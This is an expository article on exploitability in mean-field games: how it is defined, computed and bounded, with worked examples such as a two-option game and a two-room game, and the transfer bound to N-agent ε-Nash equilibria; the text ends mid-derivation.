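# Exploitability and approximate Nash equilibrium in games with many agents

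## What is exploitability in a game with many agents?

Exploitability measures how far a way of playing a game is from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every agent follows the same policy, or rule for choosing actions. The exploitability of that policy is the most that one agent could gain by switching to a different policy while the others keep following the original. A policy with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can gain by switching, and a policy with small exploitability is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

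Exploitability is harder to compute with ten thousand players than with two, because finding the best response to the others means keeping track of ten thousand interacting agents. Researchers usually avoid this by computing exploitability in a *mean-field game*, which replaces the finite crowd with an infinite one so that individual luck averages out. "Exploitability" can therefore refer to two different numbers, one for the mean-field game and one for the game with N agents, and a small value of one does not automatically mean a small value of the other.

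### The game with N agents

The finite game is a *symmetric anonymous game*. It is symmetric because all N agents have the same possible states, actions and rules. In an anonymous game, the others affect an agent only through how many of them are in each state, not which ones. The share of agents in each state is the *empirical distribution* of the population.

*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a beach with 100 positions arranged in a ring and a bar at one of them. At each step an agent moves one place left or right or stays put, and a random nudge sometimes shifts it by one more. The reward is higher near the bar and includes a small penalty for moving. It also discourages crowding through the term $-\log\mu(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of the population at the agent's own position $s$. An agent at position 12 therefore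 needs to know how crowded that position is, but not which individuals are there.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, give the general form. The game lasts $H$ steps, numbered $h=0,\dots,H-1$, and $H$ is its *horizon*. Each agent draws a starting state independently from an initial distribution $\mu_0$. At step $h$, an agent in state $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$, where $\pi$ is its policy. It then collects the reward $R(s,a,\hat\mu_h)$ and moves to a new state with probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s,a,\hat\mu_h)$, where $\hat\mu_h$ is the empirical distribution at that step. If agent 1 follows a policy $\pi'$ and the other $N-1$ agents all follow $\pi$, agent 1 can expect a total reward of

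$$J_N(\pi',\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}R(s^1_h,a^1_h,\hat\mu_h)\right],$$

where $s^1_h$ and $a^1_h$ are its state and action at step $h$. Note that $\hat\mu_h$ is random, since it depends on everybody's luck so far, and that agent 1 is itself one of the $N$ agents it counts.

A policy in this sense depends only on the time and the agent's own state. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that agents who could see everyone's states would have more policies to choose from, and that the equilibria would generally be different.

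A *best response* to $\pi$ is a policy $\pi'$ that makes $J_N(\pi',\pi)$ as large as possible. The *finite-game exploitability* of $\pi$ is what an agent gains by adopting one:

$$E_N(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_N(\pi',\pi)-J_N(\pi,\pi).$$

It is never negative, because sticking with $\pi$ is always one of the options.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Roy Radner introduced this relaxed version in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. He modeled an industry in which the same firms compete over a finite number of rounds and each firm is satisfied with a response close to its optimal one. According to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026), the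 relaxed version was introduced partly because exact best responses may be unrealistic in large markets, or analytically fragile.

If everyone in a symmetric game plays $\pi$, all agents are in the same position, so checking one of them is enough. The exploitability $E_N(\pi)$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when everyone playing $\pi$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game with N agents.

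The symmetry also settles a difference in conventions that could otherwise cause trouble. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) adds up all the players' gains from deviating, a total known as NashConv, and divides by the number of players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the largest gain instead. For players in unequal positions these can be far apart: if one player in a hundred could gain 1 and the rest nothing, the average is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. When identical agents all follow one policy, every agent has the same gain and the average equals the maximum. (NashConv itself, the undivided sum, is still N times larger.)

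### The game with infinitely many agents

Now let the number of agents go to infinity. If they all follow $\pi$ and make their random choices independently, the share of agents in each state stops being random. It follows a path that one can compute in advance. From a distribution $\mu$ today, and a policy $\pi$, tomorrow's share in state $s'$ is

$$\Gamma(\mu,\pi)(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\mu).$$

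The *population update map* $\Gamma$ splits the agents in each state by the actions they choose, then distributes each group over the next states according to the transition probabilities. Starting from $\mu_0$ and applying $\Gamma$ once per step gives a sequence of distributions, the *mean-field flow* $\mu^\pi$.

One agent in this infinite crowd faces a much simpler problem than agent 1 did above. The flow is fixed, so the agent might as well be alone in an environment whose rewards and transitions change over time on a known schedule. Its expected total reward from a policy $\pi'$, against a flow $\mu$, is

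$$V(\pi',\mu)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_h,a_h,\mu_h)\big],$$

and the *mean-field exploitability* of $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\mu^\pi)-V(\pi,\mu^\pi).$$

A policy with $E(\pi)=0$ is a *mean-field equilibrium*, meaning that it is a best response to the flow it produces. Yardim and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are *Lipschitz* in the population distribution, which means that a change in the distribution changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A mean-field equilibrium always exists under this condition but may not exist without it.

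This is the finite-horizon form of the mean-field game, and it suits situations where the crowd is heading somewhere, such as toward an exit. The other common form is *stationary*. The game never ends, a reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and the population distribution stays constant even though individuals still move around. Laurière and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, which can keep its overall shape while every bird is flying. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to looking roughly 100 steps ahead.

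In a stationary equilibrium $(\mu^*,\pi^*)$, the distribution stays constant when everyone follows $\pi^*$, so $\mu^*=\Gamma(\mu^*,\pi^*)$, and $\pi^*$ maximises the discounted reward of an agent who starts from $\mu^*$ while the population remains at $\mu^*$. Exploitability has the same formula as before, with the stationary distribution of $\pi$ in place of the flow. This assumes that $\pi$ has only one stationary distribution, an assumption Laurière and colleagues make explicitly. If there were several, the exploitability of $\pi$ would depend on which one the population had settled into.

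### How the two numbers differ

$E$ and $E_N$ both equal the best achievable reward minus the reward from conforming, but the deviating agent faces a different population in each.

In $E(\pi)$, the crowd's distribution is fixed at $\mu^\pi$, whatever the deviator does. In $E_N(\pi)$, the deviator is $1/N$ of the crowd, so moving from one state to another shifts $1/N$ of the distribution. The effect is often negligible for large $N$. But if the transition probabilities depend on the distribution, the shift slightly changes where the other agents go next, which changes the distribution again, and so on until the game ends.

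The distribution of agents across states is also random in the finite game, which affects rewards even if nobody deviates. Suppose an agent incurs a penalty equal to the distance between the share of agents in some state and one half. In the mean-field game that share may be exactly one half, so the penalty is zero. In a finite population the share fluctuates above and below one half, and the agent incurs a penalty in both cases. So $J_N(\pi,\pi)$, the reward from conforming, generally differs from its mean-field counterpart $V(\pi,\mu^\pi)$.

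The mean-field game and the N-agent game share vocabulary, so the distinction between them is easy to miss. Laurière and colleagues call a policy with $E(\pi)<\varepsilon$ an "ε-Nash equilibrium". This is accurate for the mean-field game, but applying the term to the N-agent game also requires an inequality that bounds $E_N(\pi)$ by $E(\pi)$ plus an error depending on N.

### A game with two options

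The smallest useful example has one step and no states. Each agent chooses option A or option B, once, without seeing what the others do. Option B pays 0. Option A pays $-f(x)$, where $x$ is the share of agents choosing A, minus one half. The function $f$ satisfies $f(0)=0$ and is positive everywhere else. So A costs nothing if the population splits evenly, and costs something if it does not. (The relevant population distribution here is the share choosing each action, as in what Laurière and colleagues call a static game.)

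A policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of choosing A. If infinitely many agents all use $p$, the share choosing A is exactly $p$, and A pays $-f(p-\tfrac12)$. An agent who conforms chooses A with probability $p$ and expects $-p\,f(p-\tfrac12)$. An agent who deviates can do no better than 0, since neither option ever pays more than that, and can secure 0 by choosing B. The gain from deviating is therefore

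$$E(p)=p\cdot f(p-\tfrac12).$$

The product is zero only if $p=0$ or $f(p-\tfrac12)=0$, which happens only at $p=\tfrac12$. The game therefore has exactly two mean-field equilibria of this kind.

They are equilibria for different reasons. At $p=0$ everyone chooses B, and an agent who switched to A would lose $f(-\tfrac12)$. At $p=\tfrac12$ both options have a payoff of 0, so an agent neither gains nor loses by deviating. The mean-field calculation gives both policies zero exploitability, though a finite population playing $p=\tfrac12$ will seldom split exactly in half.

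For example, if $f(x)=|x|$, exploitability is 0 at $p=0$, rises to 1/16 at $p=\tfrac14$, falls back to 0 at $p=\tfrac12$, and rises to 1/2 when everyone chooses A.

Both equilibria of this game give everyone the highest reward available, but equilibria in other games may not, because exploitability measures only the incentive to deviate. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a standard example in which a large population chooses between two roads. One road always costs 1, and the other costs $m$, the share of the population using it. In the only equilibrium, everybody takes the second road at a cost of 1 each. The average cost is lowest, at 0.75, when half the population takes each road. The population would split this way if every agent chose its road by flipping a fair coin, but an agent could then cut its expected cost from 0.75 to 0.5 by always taking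 the second road. The coin-flip strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, even though its outcome is better than that of the equilibrium, which has an exploitability of 0.

### Where the ideas came from

Games with infinitely many players were studied before the term "mean-field game" existed. Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players, none of whom has any weight individually. It also showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, such a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

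Some three decades later, the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions and a group working on control theory introduced mean-field games. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, looked for control laws that are optimal against the "mass effect" of the population and that reproduce this effect when everybody applies them. The condition $E(\pi)=0$ expresses this requirement in a single equation. According to Laurière and colleagues, the practical advance over the earlier theory is that a mean-field game never has to represent the continuum of players, which would take delicate measure theory to handle a continuum of independent random variables rigorously. It needs only one representative agent and a distribution.

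Exploitability came from computational game theory, particularly work on poker. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) attributes much of the progress in heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes, to researchers' ability to measure how closely a strategy approximated a Nash equilibrium. Perrin and colleagues introduced the measure to mean-field games in 2020. Until then, researchers had mostly judged numerical methods for these games by distances between population distributions or between value functions.

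Such distances can mislead. In *fictitious play*, a learning method that repeatedly computes a best response to the average of all past populations, the population changes less and less from round to round whether or not it is approaching an equilibrium, because each new round carries less weight in the average than the one before. Rewards can mislead too. Garrido-Merchán simulates a population learning rock-paper-scissors in a model where actions that do better than average become more common. The population starts with 40% rock, 35% paper and 25% scissors and circles the equilibrium forever, but its average reward stays at zero throughout, which looks like convergence on a training chart. Exploitability detects the problem from the start. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an agent who always played paper against the starting population would gain 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 per game.

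Exploitability became a routine way to track the progress of algorithms for mean-field games. Its meaning for finite populations received less attention, and *Risk-averse mean field games* (2023) remarks that work on how well mean-field games approximate finite ones had rarely focused on it. The bounds that Yardim and colleagues proved in 2024 apply to exact mean-field equilibria, where $E(\pi)=0$, but a learning algorithm normally stops while exploitability is still small and positive.

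## How is exploitability computed, and what does its size mean?

If the horizon is finite and the rewards and transition probabilities are known, computing $E(\pi)$ takes two sweeps through time. A forward sweep finds the crowd when everybody follows $\pi$. A backward sweep finds the most a single agent could earn in that crowd. The exploitability is this maximum minus what an agent earns by following $\pi$.

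### Forward, then backward

The forward sweep computes the flow $\mu^\pi$ with the population update map $\Gamma$ and stores it. Every reward $R(s,a,\mu^\pi_h)$ and every transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a,\mu^\pi_h)$ is then just a number, and backward induction solves the deviating agent's problem from the last step to the first. Write $v_h(s)$ for the most that an agent in state $s$ can still earn from step $h$ onward. Nothing remains after the last step, so $v_H(s)=0$, and for the earlier steps

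$$v_h(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a,\mu^\pi_h)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,\mu^\pi_h)\,v_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

Averaging $v_0$ over the initial distribution gives the reward of a best response. The conforming agent needs no recursion, because its probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ is simply $\mu^\pi_h(s)$:

$$V(\pi,\mu^\pi)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi_h(s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s)\,R(s,a,\mu^\pi_h).$$

This example is small enough to compute by hand. A population occupies two rooms for three steps, and everyone starts in the left room. At each step, an agent earns a reward equal to the share of the population in the other room, then stays or crosses. Under $\pi$, every agent crosses with probability 1/4, whichever room it is in.

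| Step | Share in left room | Reward in left room | Reward in right room | $v_h$(left) | $v_h$(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11/8 | 19/8 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 11/8 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The forward sweep fills in the shares from top to bottom, which determines the rewards. The backward sweep then fills in the last two columns from bottom to top. The best response is to cross immediately and stay in the right room, for a total of 11/8. A conforming agent earns 27/32 on average, so $E(\pi) = 11/8 - 27/32 = 17/32$, or about 0.53.

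The forward sweep has to finish before the backward sweep begins. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) proves that the current population distribution does not in general determine an action's current value, because two policies can produce the same distribution now and different distributions later.

Each sweep goes through every combination of step, state, action and next state at most once, so it takes on the order of $H|S|^2|A|$ operations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. On the 100-position beach, with three actions, three possible destinations for each and 15 moves, a sweep covers 13,500 combinations. The number of agents does not affect this, because a crowd of any size is represented by a list of 100 shares. By comparison, there are more than $10^{240}$ ways to distribute 10,000 anonymous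 agents over 100 positions.

A shock that affects every agent at once, such as a change in the weather, makes the calculation require more computation. Perrin and colleagues account for such shocks by computing a separate distribution for every history of shocks. With two possible shocks per step, 15 steps produce 32,768 histories.

The calculation averages the gain over starting states, so an agent starting in a particular state may gain more than $E(\pi)$. Some earlier work measured the gain from every possible state at every time. Perrin and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to states that agents rarely reach. The drawback of their choice is that $E(\pi)$ does not depend on what $\pi$ prescribes in states that no agent following $\pi$ visits.

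### Stationary games

A stationary game has no last step to work back from, and one must find the stationary distribution of $\pi$ before computing a best response to that distribution. Algorithms for these games often keep a guess $\mu$ of the distribution alongside the policy. The policy may be suboptimal against $\mu$, and $\mu$ may differ from the distribution the policy produces. For example, walking straight to the bar is an excellent policy if the beach around it is empty, but the beach will be crowded there if everyone does the same.

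These two errors add up in a simple way. Let $\lambda$ be the long-run distribution of an agent who follows $\pi$ while the transition probabilities stay as they are at $\mu$. Let $G(\pi,\mu)$ be the gain from a best response to $\mu$, and suppose that changing the population distribution changes any policy's discounted reward by at most $C$ times the size of the change. Replacing $\mu$ with $\lambda$ then moves the best achievable reward by at most $C\|\mu-\lambda\|$, and the reward of $\pi$ by at most the same amount, so

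$$\text{gain from a best response to }\lambda\;\le\;G(\pi,\mu)+2C\,\|\mu-\lambda\|.$$

*Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this form to analyse an algorithm that reduces the two terms separately. An inner loop improves the policy against a fixed $\mu$, and an outer loop moves $\mu$ toward the distribution the improved policy produces. When the game is fully known, reaching an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ inner steps per outer update, while the number of outer updates grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The proof assumes, among other things, that the outer updates bring different distributions closer together.

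The constant $C$ can be large. Rewards that depend on the crowd contribute an estimated factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and transitions that depend on it contribute about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. For a discount factor of 0.99, these are 100 and about 10,000, so when transitions depend on the crowd, the bound is useful only if the mismatch is tiny.

The definition of $\lambda$ also uses transition probabilities frozen at $\mu$. If the transitions depend on the crowd and $\lambda$ differs from $\mu$, a population with distribution $\lambda$ will generally drift away from it. A policy could then be a best response to $\lambda$ without being an equilibrium. A low value is therefore conclusive only if $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are also close.

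Ocello and colleagues also add a bonus for randomising to the reward, equal to $\eta$ times the entropy of the agent's action, which makes the best response unique. The exploitability they compute is therefore for the game with this bonus. Since the entropy of a choice among $|A|$ actions is at most $\log|A|$, the values for the two games differ by at most $\eta\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. Whether this difference is negligible depends on $\eta$. They run a crowd simulation on a 5×5 grid with $\eta=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$. With five actions (four directions and staying put), the bonus can reach 0.08 per step in the first case and 0.48 in the second, while the game's own reward for staying put is only 0.2.

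### Checking a policy and finding one

Freezing the transitions simplifies the computation, because with $\mu$ fixed, $\lambda$ is the solution of a system of linear equations. Without freezing, one must find a distribution that satisfies $\mu=\Gamma(\mu,\pi)$, where the transition probabilities depend on the unknown $\mu$. If $\Gamma$ always brings distributions closer together by some fixed factor, applying it repeatedly converges to the solution. But Yardim and colleagues prove that the general problem is PPAD-complete, even when the policy is given and an approximate solution is enough. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, are the hardest in the class, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

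In their proof, Yardim and colleagues encode a circuit as a population of agents. They create one state for each gate and choose the transition probabilities so that the share of agents in that state represents the gate's output. A stationary distribution then corresponds to a set of outputs consistent with every gate. Finding such a set is hard because the circuit may contain loops.

In a finite-horizon game, the two sweeps can always compute a policy's exploitability, but finding a policy with low exploitability can be hard. Yardim and colleagues show that reaching an exploitability below a certain constant divided by $|S|$ is PPAD-complete, even in two-step games whose transitions do not depend on the population.

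A variant of the result, for rewards that are linear in the distribution, has a proof that is easy to follow. Take any two-player game and let half the population start as "player 1" and half as "player 2". In the first step each agent picks one of its player's strategies and moves to a state reserved for that strategy. In the second step it receives the average payoff of that strategy against the other half of the population. A mean-field equilibrium of this population game gives an equilibrium of the original two-player game, so solving the first cannot be easier in general than solving the second. (In this variant the required accuracy is part of the input, which leaves open the possibility of an algorithm that is fast when the accuracy is coarse.)

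These are worst-case results, and games with more structure can be much easier. They also do not make exploitability less useful as a test, because in a known finite-horizon game the two sweeps check any policy the same way, whether it comes from a proven algorithm, a neural network or a guess.

### When the best response has to be learned

Often nobody knows the transition probabilities, or there are too many states to sweep through. Laurière and colleagues describe how to replace backward induction with reinforcement learning in such cases. In Q-learning, for instance, an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate toward the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. The agent does not need to observe the crowd, because against a fixed flow the rewards and transitions it experiences contain all the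 information it needs.

Suppose that learning produces a policy $\hat\pi$. It is one of the deviations over which the definition of exploitability takes a maximum, so

$$V(\hat\pi,\mu^\pi)-V(\pi,\mu^\pi)\;\le\;E(\pi).$$

This *approximate exploitability* is a lower bound. Computing the best response exactly within a limited set of policies also gives a lower bound. In the two-room game, a learner that discovered the benefit of crossing immediately but otherwise followed $\pi$ would gain 15/32, while the true exploitability is 17/32. Among policies with a single crossing probability for both rooms and all steps, the best is to cross every time, which gains 9/32, about half the true exploitability.

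A large learned gain therefore proves that a policy is exploitable, but a small one may only mean that the learner was weak. Similarly, if $\pi_1$ has a lower approximate exploitability than $\pi_2$, it may be closer to equilibrium or just harder to learn against. These limits also apply when researchers estimate $E_N$ by training one agent against $N-1$ simulated copies of a policy. Sampling error can also push the estimate above the true exploitability, particularly if researchers train several deviators and report the best one's score on the same episodes used to select it.

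An upper bound on exploitability has to account for what the learner does not know. Makkar and colleagues compute one from logged data, using a method that keeps every candidate model of the game that fits the data reasonably well. For a given policy, the method takes the highest reward that any deviation could earn under any of these models and subtracts the lowest reward that conforming could earn under any of them. If the true model is among those kept, the difference is at least the policy's true exploitability. The method then selects the policy with the smallest difference.

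Their data contain another source of error. Each logged episode records one agent's path and, at each step, a snapshot of $K$ other agents drawn at random from an infinite population. The guarantee on the selected policy's exploitability has one error term that shrinks like the inverse square root of the number of episodes and another of order $K^{-1/2}$, which remains even with infinitely many episodes. The recorded rewards and transitions reflect the actual crowd, but the log contains only a noisy sample of it, so the fitted models associate them with slightly wrong crowds. Going from 100 to 400 agents per snapshot halves the $K^{-1/2}$ term. $K$ is the number of agents in each snapshot and is unrelated to the size $N$ of a finite game.

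The guarantee requires the true model to be one of the candidates, rewards and transitions to vary continuously with the crowd, and the log to be informative about some equilibrium and deviations from it. The full procedure is also computationally intractable, so Makkar and colleagues tested only the part that learns a compact summary of the crowd. They used a one-step routing game with 400 combinations of trip and route, where travel times depend on the loads on just 56 road segments. Because they had built the game, they could compute the exact exploitability of each resulting policy. The learned summary led to better policies than models that ignored the crowd or made poorer use of its structure, and with enough data it came close to models given the true segment loads.

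### Units and scale

Exploitability has the units of reward. If rewards are minutes saved, $E(\pi)$ is measured in minutes over the whole game, and expressing the rewards in seconds makes it 60 times larger without changing anyone's behaviour. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change exploitability, since conforming and deviating agents both receive it. The same is true of adding any reward term that depends only on the crowd, not on the agent's own state or action.

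Perrin and colleagues therefore consider the absolute value of exploitability not meaningful, and recommend comparing it with a reference point such as the exploitability of the algorithm's initial policy. This works well for tracking one algorithm on one game, but it is a flawed way to compare results because, as they also mention, it depends on the initial policy. A final exploitability of 0.1 is a 90% improvement if the algorithm started at 1, but a 50% improvement if it started at 0.2.

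One can also divide exploitability by the largest conceivable gain. If every reward lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, no deviation can gain more than $H(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$ over $H$ steps, or $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted case. The result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and for the two-room policy it is 17/96, or about 0.18.

This makes games of different lengths roughly comparable. But a fraction of 0.01 in a game of 100 steps could mean that an agent can gain 1% of the reward range at every step by changing its policy, or that it can gain the entire range at one step and nothing at the others. A severe penalty also widens the range, which makes every policy look good even if agents almost never incur the penalty. In the beach example the range is infinite, because the crowding term $-\log\mu(s)$ grows without limit as a position empties.

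It is sometimes better to compare the gain from a deviation with the resources needed to find and carry it out. In the two-room game, an agent has no reason to switch to the best response for a gain of 0.53 if those resources are worth 0.6 to it.

### Low exploitability far from equilibrium

A policy can be some distance from any equilibrium while offering very little incentive to leave it. Take the two-option game again, with $f(x)=x^2$, so that

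$$E(p)=p\,(p-\tfrac12)^2.$$

At $p=0.4$ the exploitability is 0.004, although the policy is 0.1 away from the equilibrium at 1/2. At $p=0.02$ it is nearly the same, about 0.0046, but this policy is close to the other equilibrium, where everyone chooses B. The two values therefore do not distinguish a population that mostly avoids option A from one that splits almost evenly. Between the two equilibria, $E(p)$ never exceeds 1/54, or about 0.019.

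Even near a single equilibrium, how exploitability relates to distance depends on the shape of the payoffs. Close to $p=\tfrac12$, exploitability is about half the squared distance, so a value of 0.0001 corresponds to a distance of about 0.014. Close to $p=0$, it is about a quarter of the distance, so the same value corresponds to a distance of about 0.0004. With $f(x)=x^4$, the policy $p=0.4$ would have an exploitability of 0.00004.

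If rewards and transitions are continuous, a sequence of policies whose exploitability goes to zero must approach the set of equilibria. But this result gives no rate of convergence and does not determine which equilibrium the policies approach.

A stronger assumption does give a rate. Suppose the transitions do not depend on the crowd, and the reward is the sum of a part $\tilde r(s,a)$ that ignores the crowd and a part $\bar r(s,\mu)$ that ignores the action. The game is *strongly monotone* if, for some $c>0$ and all distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

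$$\sum_s\big(\mu(s)-\mu'(s)\big)\big(\bar r(s,\mu)-\bar r(s,\mu')\big)\le -c\,\|\mu-\mu'\|_1^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. Roughly, states become less rewarding as they fill up, and do so at a minimum rate.

Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium with flow $\mu^*$. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$ is one possible deviation, so $E(\pi)\ge V(\pi^*,\mu^\pi)-V(\pi,\mu^\pi)$. Against the equilibrium flow $\pi^*$ does at least as well as $\pi$, so $V(\pi^*,\mu^*)-V(\pi,\mu^*)\ge0$. Subtracting this non-negative quantity from the right-hand side of the first inequality cancels all the terms in $\tilde r$, and strong monotonicity applied at each step leaves

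$$E(\pi)\;\ge\;c\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\|\mu^\pi_h-\mu^*_h\|_1^2.$$

The distance to the equilibrium flow is then at most of order $\sqrt{E(\pi)/c}$. The equilibrium flow is therefore unique, which rules out the two-option game with $f(x)=x^2$.

The beach game qualifies, because Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives $c=1$ for its crowding term $-\log\mu(s)$. An exploitability of 0.01 therefore guarantees that the absolute differences add up to at most 0.1 at any step, so at most 5% of the crowd is in the wrong place.

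The inequality concerns flows, and two different policies can produce the same flow. Entropy bonuses provide some control over the policies themselves. Ocello and colleagues show that, for a fixed population distribution, the squared distance between a policy and the optimal one is at most $2/(\eta(1-\gamma))$ times the difference between their rewards. This bound weakens as the bonus shrinks or the effective horizon lengthens.

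### Following an algorithm with exploitability

The standard convergence result stated in terms of exploitability is for fictitious play, which computes a best response in each round to the average of all past population flows. The policy that produces this average flow mixes the past best responses, weighting each one in each state by the share of its population in that state. This relies on transitions that do not depend on the population, since otherwise there might be no policy whose flow is the average.

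Tracking exploitability adds little computation, because the best response in the definition of $E$ is the same one the algorithm uses for its next round.

Perrin and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the rounds merge into continuous time $t$. They assume that the transitions ignore the crowd and that the game is monotone in the weaker sense, with $c=0$ in the condition above. They then prove that the exploitability of the average policy satisfies

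$$\frac{dE}{dt}\le-\frac{E}{t}.$$

The product $t\,E$ therefore never increases, so from time 1 onward the exploitability $E$ is at most its value at time 1 divided by $t$. The same result holds with shocks that affect everybody, provided that policies can depend on the history of shocks.

The theorem does not cover the algorithm one would actually run, which proceeds in separate rounds. For that version, Perrin and colleagues only conjecture a slower rate of order $t^{-1/2}$. They tested the algorithm on the beach game and on a game with 100 states in which agents prefer to stay near the population's average position. With backward induction and exact population distributions, exploitability fell at a rate close to $1/t$ in both games, faster than conjectured. With Q-learning and distributions estimated from samples, it fell more slowly.

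In the beach example, where the strong form of monotonicity holds, when exploitability falls like $1/t$, the crowd's distance from the equilibrium flow falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$. Cutting the share of misplaced agents from 5% to 0.5% could therefore take a hundred times as many rounds.

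## Why does low exploitability give an approximate Nash equilibrium among N agents?

Suppose that, whatever policy an agent chooses, it earns almost the same in the N-agent game as in the mean-field game. The gain from deviating must then be almost the same in both games too. The *transfer error* makes "almost" precise. If everyone else follows $\pi$, it is

$$a_N=\max_{\pi'}\big|J_N(\pi',\pi)-V(\pi',\mu^\pi)\big|,$$

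the largest difference, over all policies $\pi'$ of one agent, between what that agent expects to earn among N agents and what it would earn against the mean-field flow. The two exploitabilities then satisfy

$$|E_N(\pi)-E(\pi)|\le 2a_N.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $b$ be a best response to $\pi$ in the N-agent game, so that $E_N(\pi)=J_N(b,\pi)-J_N(\pi,\pi)$. Replacing each of these two rewards with its mean-field counterpart costs at most $a_N$, so

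$$E_N(\pi)\le V(b,\mu^\pi)-V(\pi,\mu^\pi)+2a_N\le E(\pi)+2a_N.$$

The last step holds because $b$ is one of the deviations over which $E(\pi)$ takes its maximum. If we start from a best response to the mean-field flow and make the same replacements in reverse, we get $E(\pi)\le E_N(\pi)+2a_N$.

A policy with mean-field exploitability $\delta$ is therefore a $(\delta+2a_N)$-Nash equilibrium of the game with N agents.

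This argument does not require $\pi$ to be an equilibrium or close to one, so it also applies to the output of an algorithm stopped early. A theorem about exact equilibria would not be enough, even if it allowed for small differences between policies, because a policy with low exploitability can be far from every equilibrium.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the gain from deviating in the finite game. If $E(\pi)$ exceeds $2a_N$, an agent in that game can gain by deviating. If a learned deviation gains $g$ against the mean-field flow, it gains at least $g-2a_N$ against $N-1$ actual agents. However, certifying an approximate equilibrium requires an upper bound on $E(\pi)$, such as the exact value from the two sweeps.

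There is little reason to keep training once $\delta$ is well below $2a_N$. Reducing $\delta$ further hardly improves the guarantee, because most of the remaining error comes from the size of the population.

In an appendix, Yardim and colleagues extend their bound for exact equilibria to a policy with exploitability $\delta$. Their extended bound is $2\delta$ plus terms that vanish as N grows, but the subtraction above shows that the $2\delta$ can be replaced by $\delta$.

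### A check with 100 agents

The two-option game is simple enough to compute exactly. Let $f(x)=x^2$, $p=0.4$ and $N=100$. In the mean-field game, option A has cost 0.01 and, as before, $E(p)=0.004$.

Among 100 agents, an agent that chooses A is itself part of the share choosing A. The other 99 contribute 39.6 on average, which makes the expected share 0.406, and the variance of the share is $99\times0.24/100^2=0.002376$. The expected cost of option A is the squared distance of the mean from one half, plus the variance:

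$$(0.406-0.5)^2+0.002376=0.011212.$$

The agent's own choice brings the split closer to even, which lowers the cost by about 0.0012, but randomness in the others' choices raises it by about 0.0024.

The best response is still to choose B and earn 0, so $E_N(p)=0.4\times0.011212$, or about 0.0045. The transfer error is largest for an agent that always chooses A, at $0.011212-0.01=0.001212$. So $2a_N$ is about 0.0024, and by the inequality $E_N(p)$ lies between 0.0016 and 0.0064.

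The actual difference, about 0.0005, is a fifth of what the inequality allows. The best response earns exactly 0 in both games, so it contributes no error, and the conforming agent is exposed to the error in option A only 40% of the time. In general, only the errors for $\pi$ and for the best responses affect the comparison, while $a_N$ is a maximum over all policies. The maximum is useful because one can bound it without knowing the best response in the N-agent game, which is hard to compute.

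### Bounding the transfer error

In a game with several steps, small errors in the population distribution can affect the errors at later steps, so we have to track them over time. The argument below is essentially the one that Yardim and colleagues give for finite state spaces, with simpler constants.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $L_P$ and $L_R$ be the Lipschitz constants of the transition probabilities and the rewards with respect to the population distribution. Agent 1 follows any policy $\pi'$ and the others follow $\pi$. Write

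$$e_h=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_h-\mu^\pi_h\|_1$$

for the expected distance between the actual population and the mean-field flow at step $h$. Three things contribute to this distance at the next step.

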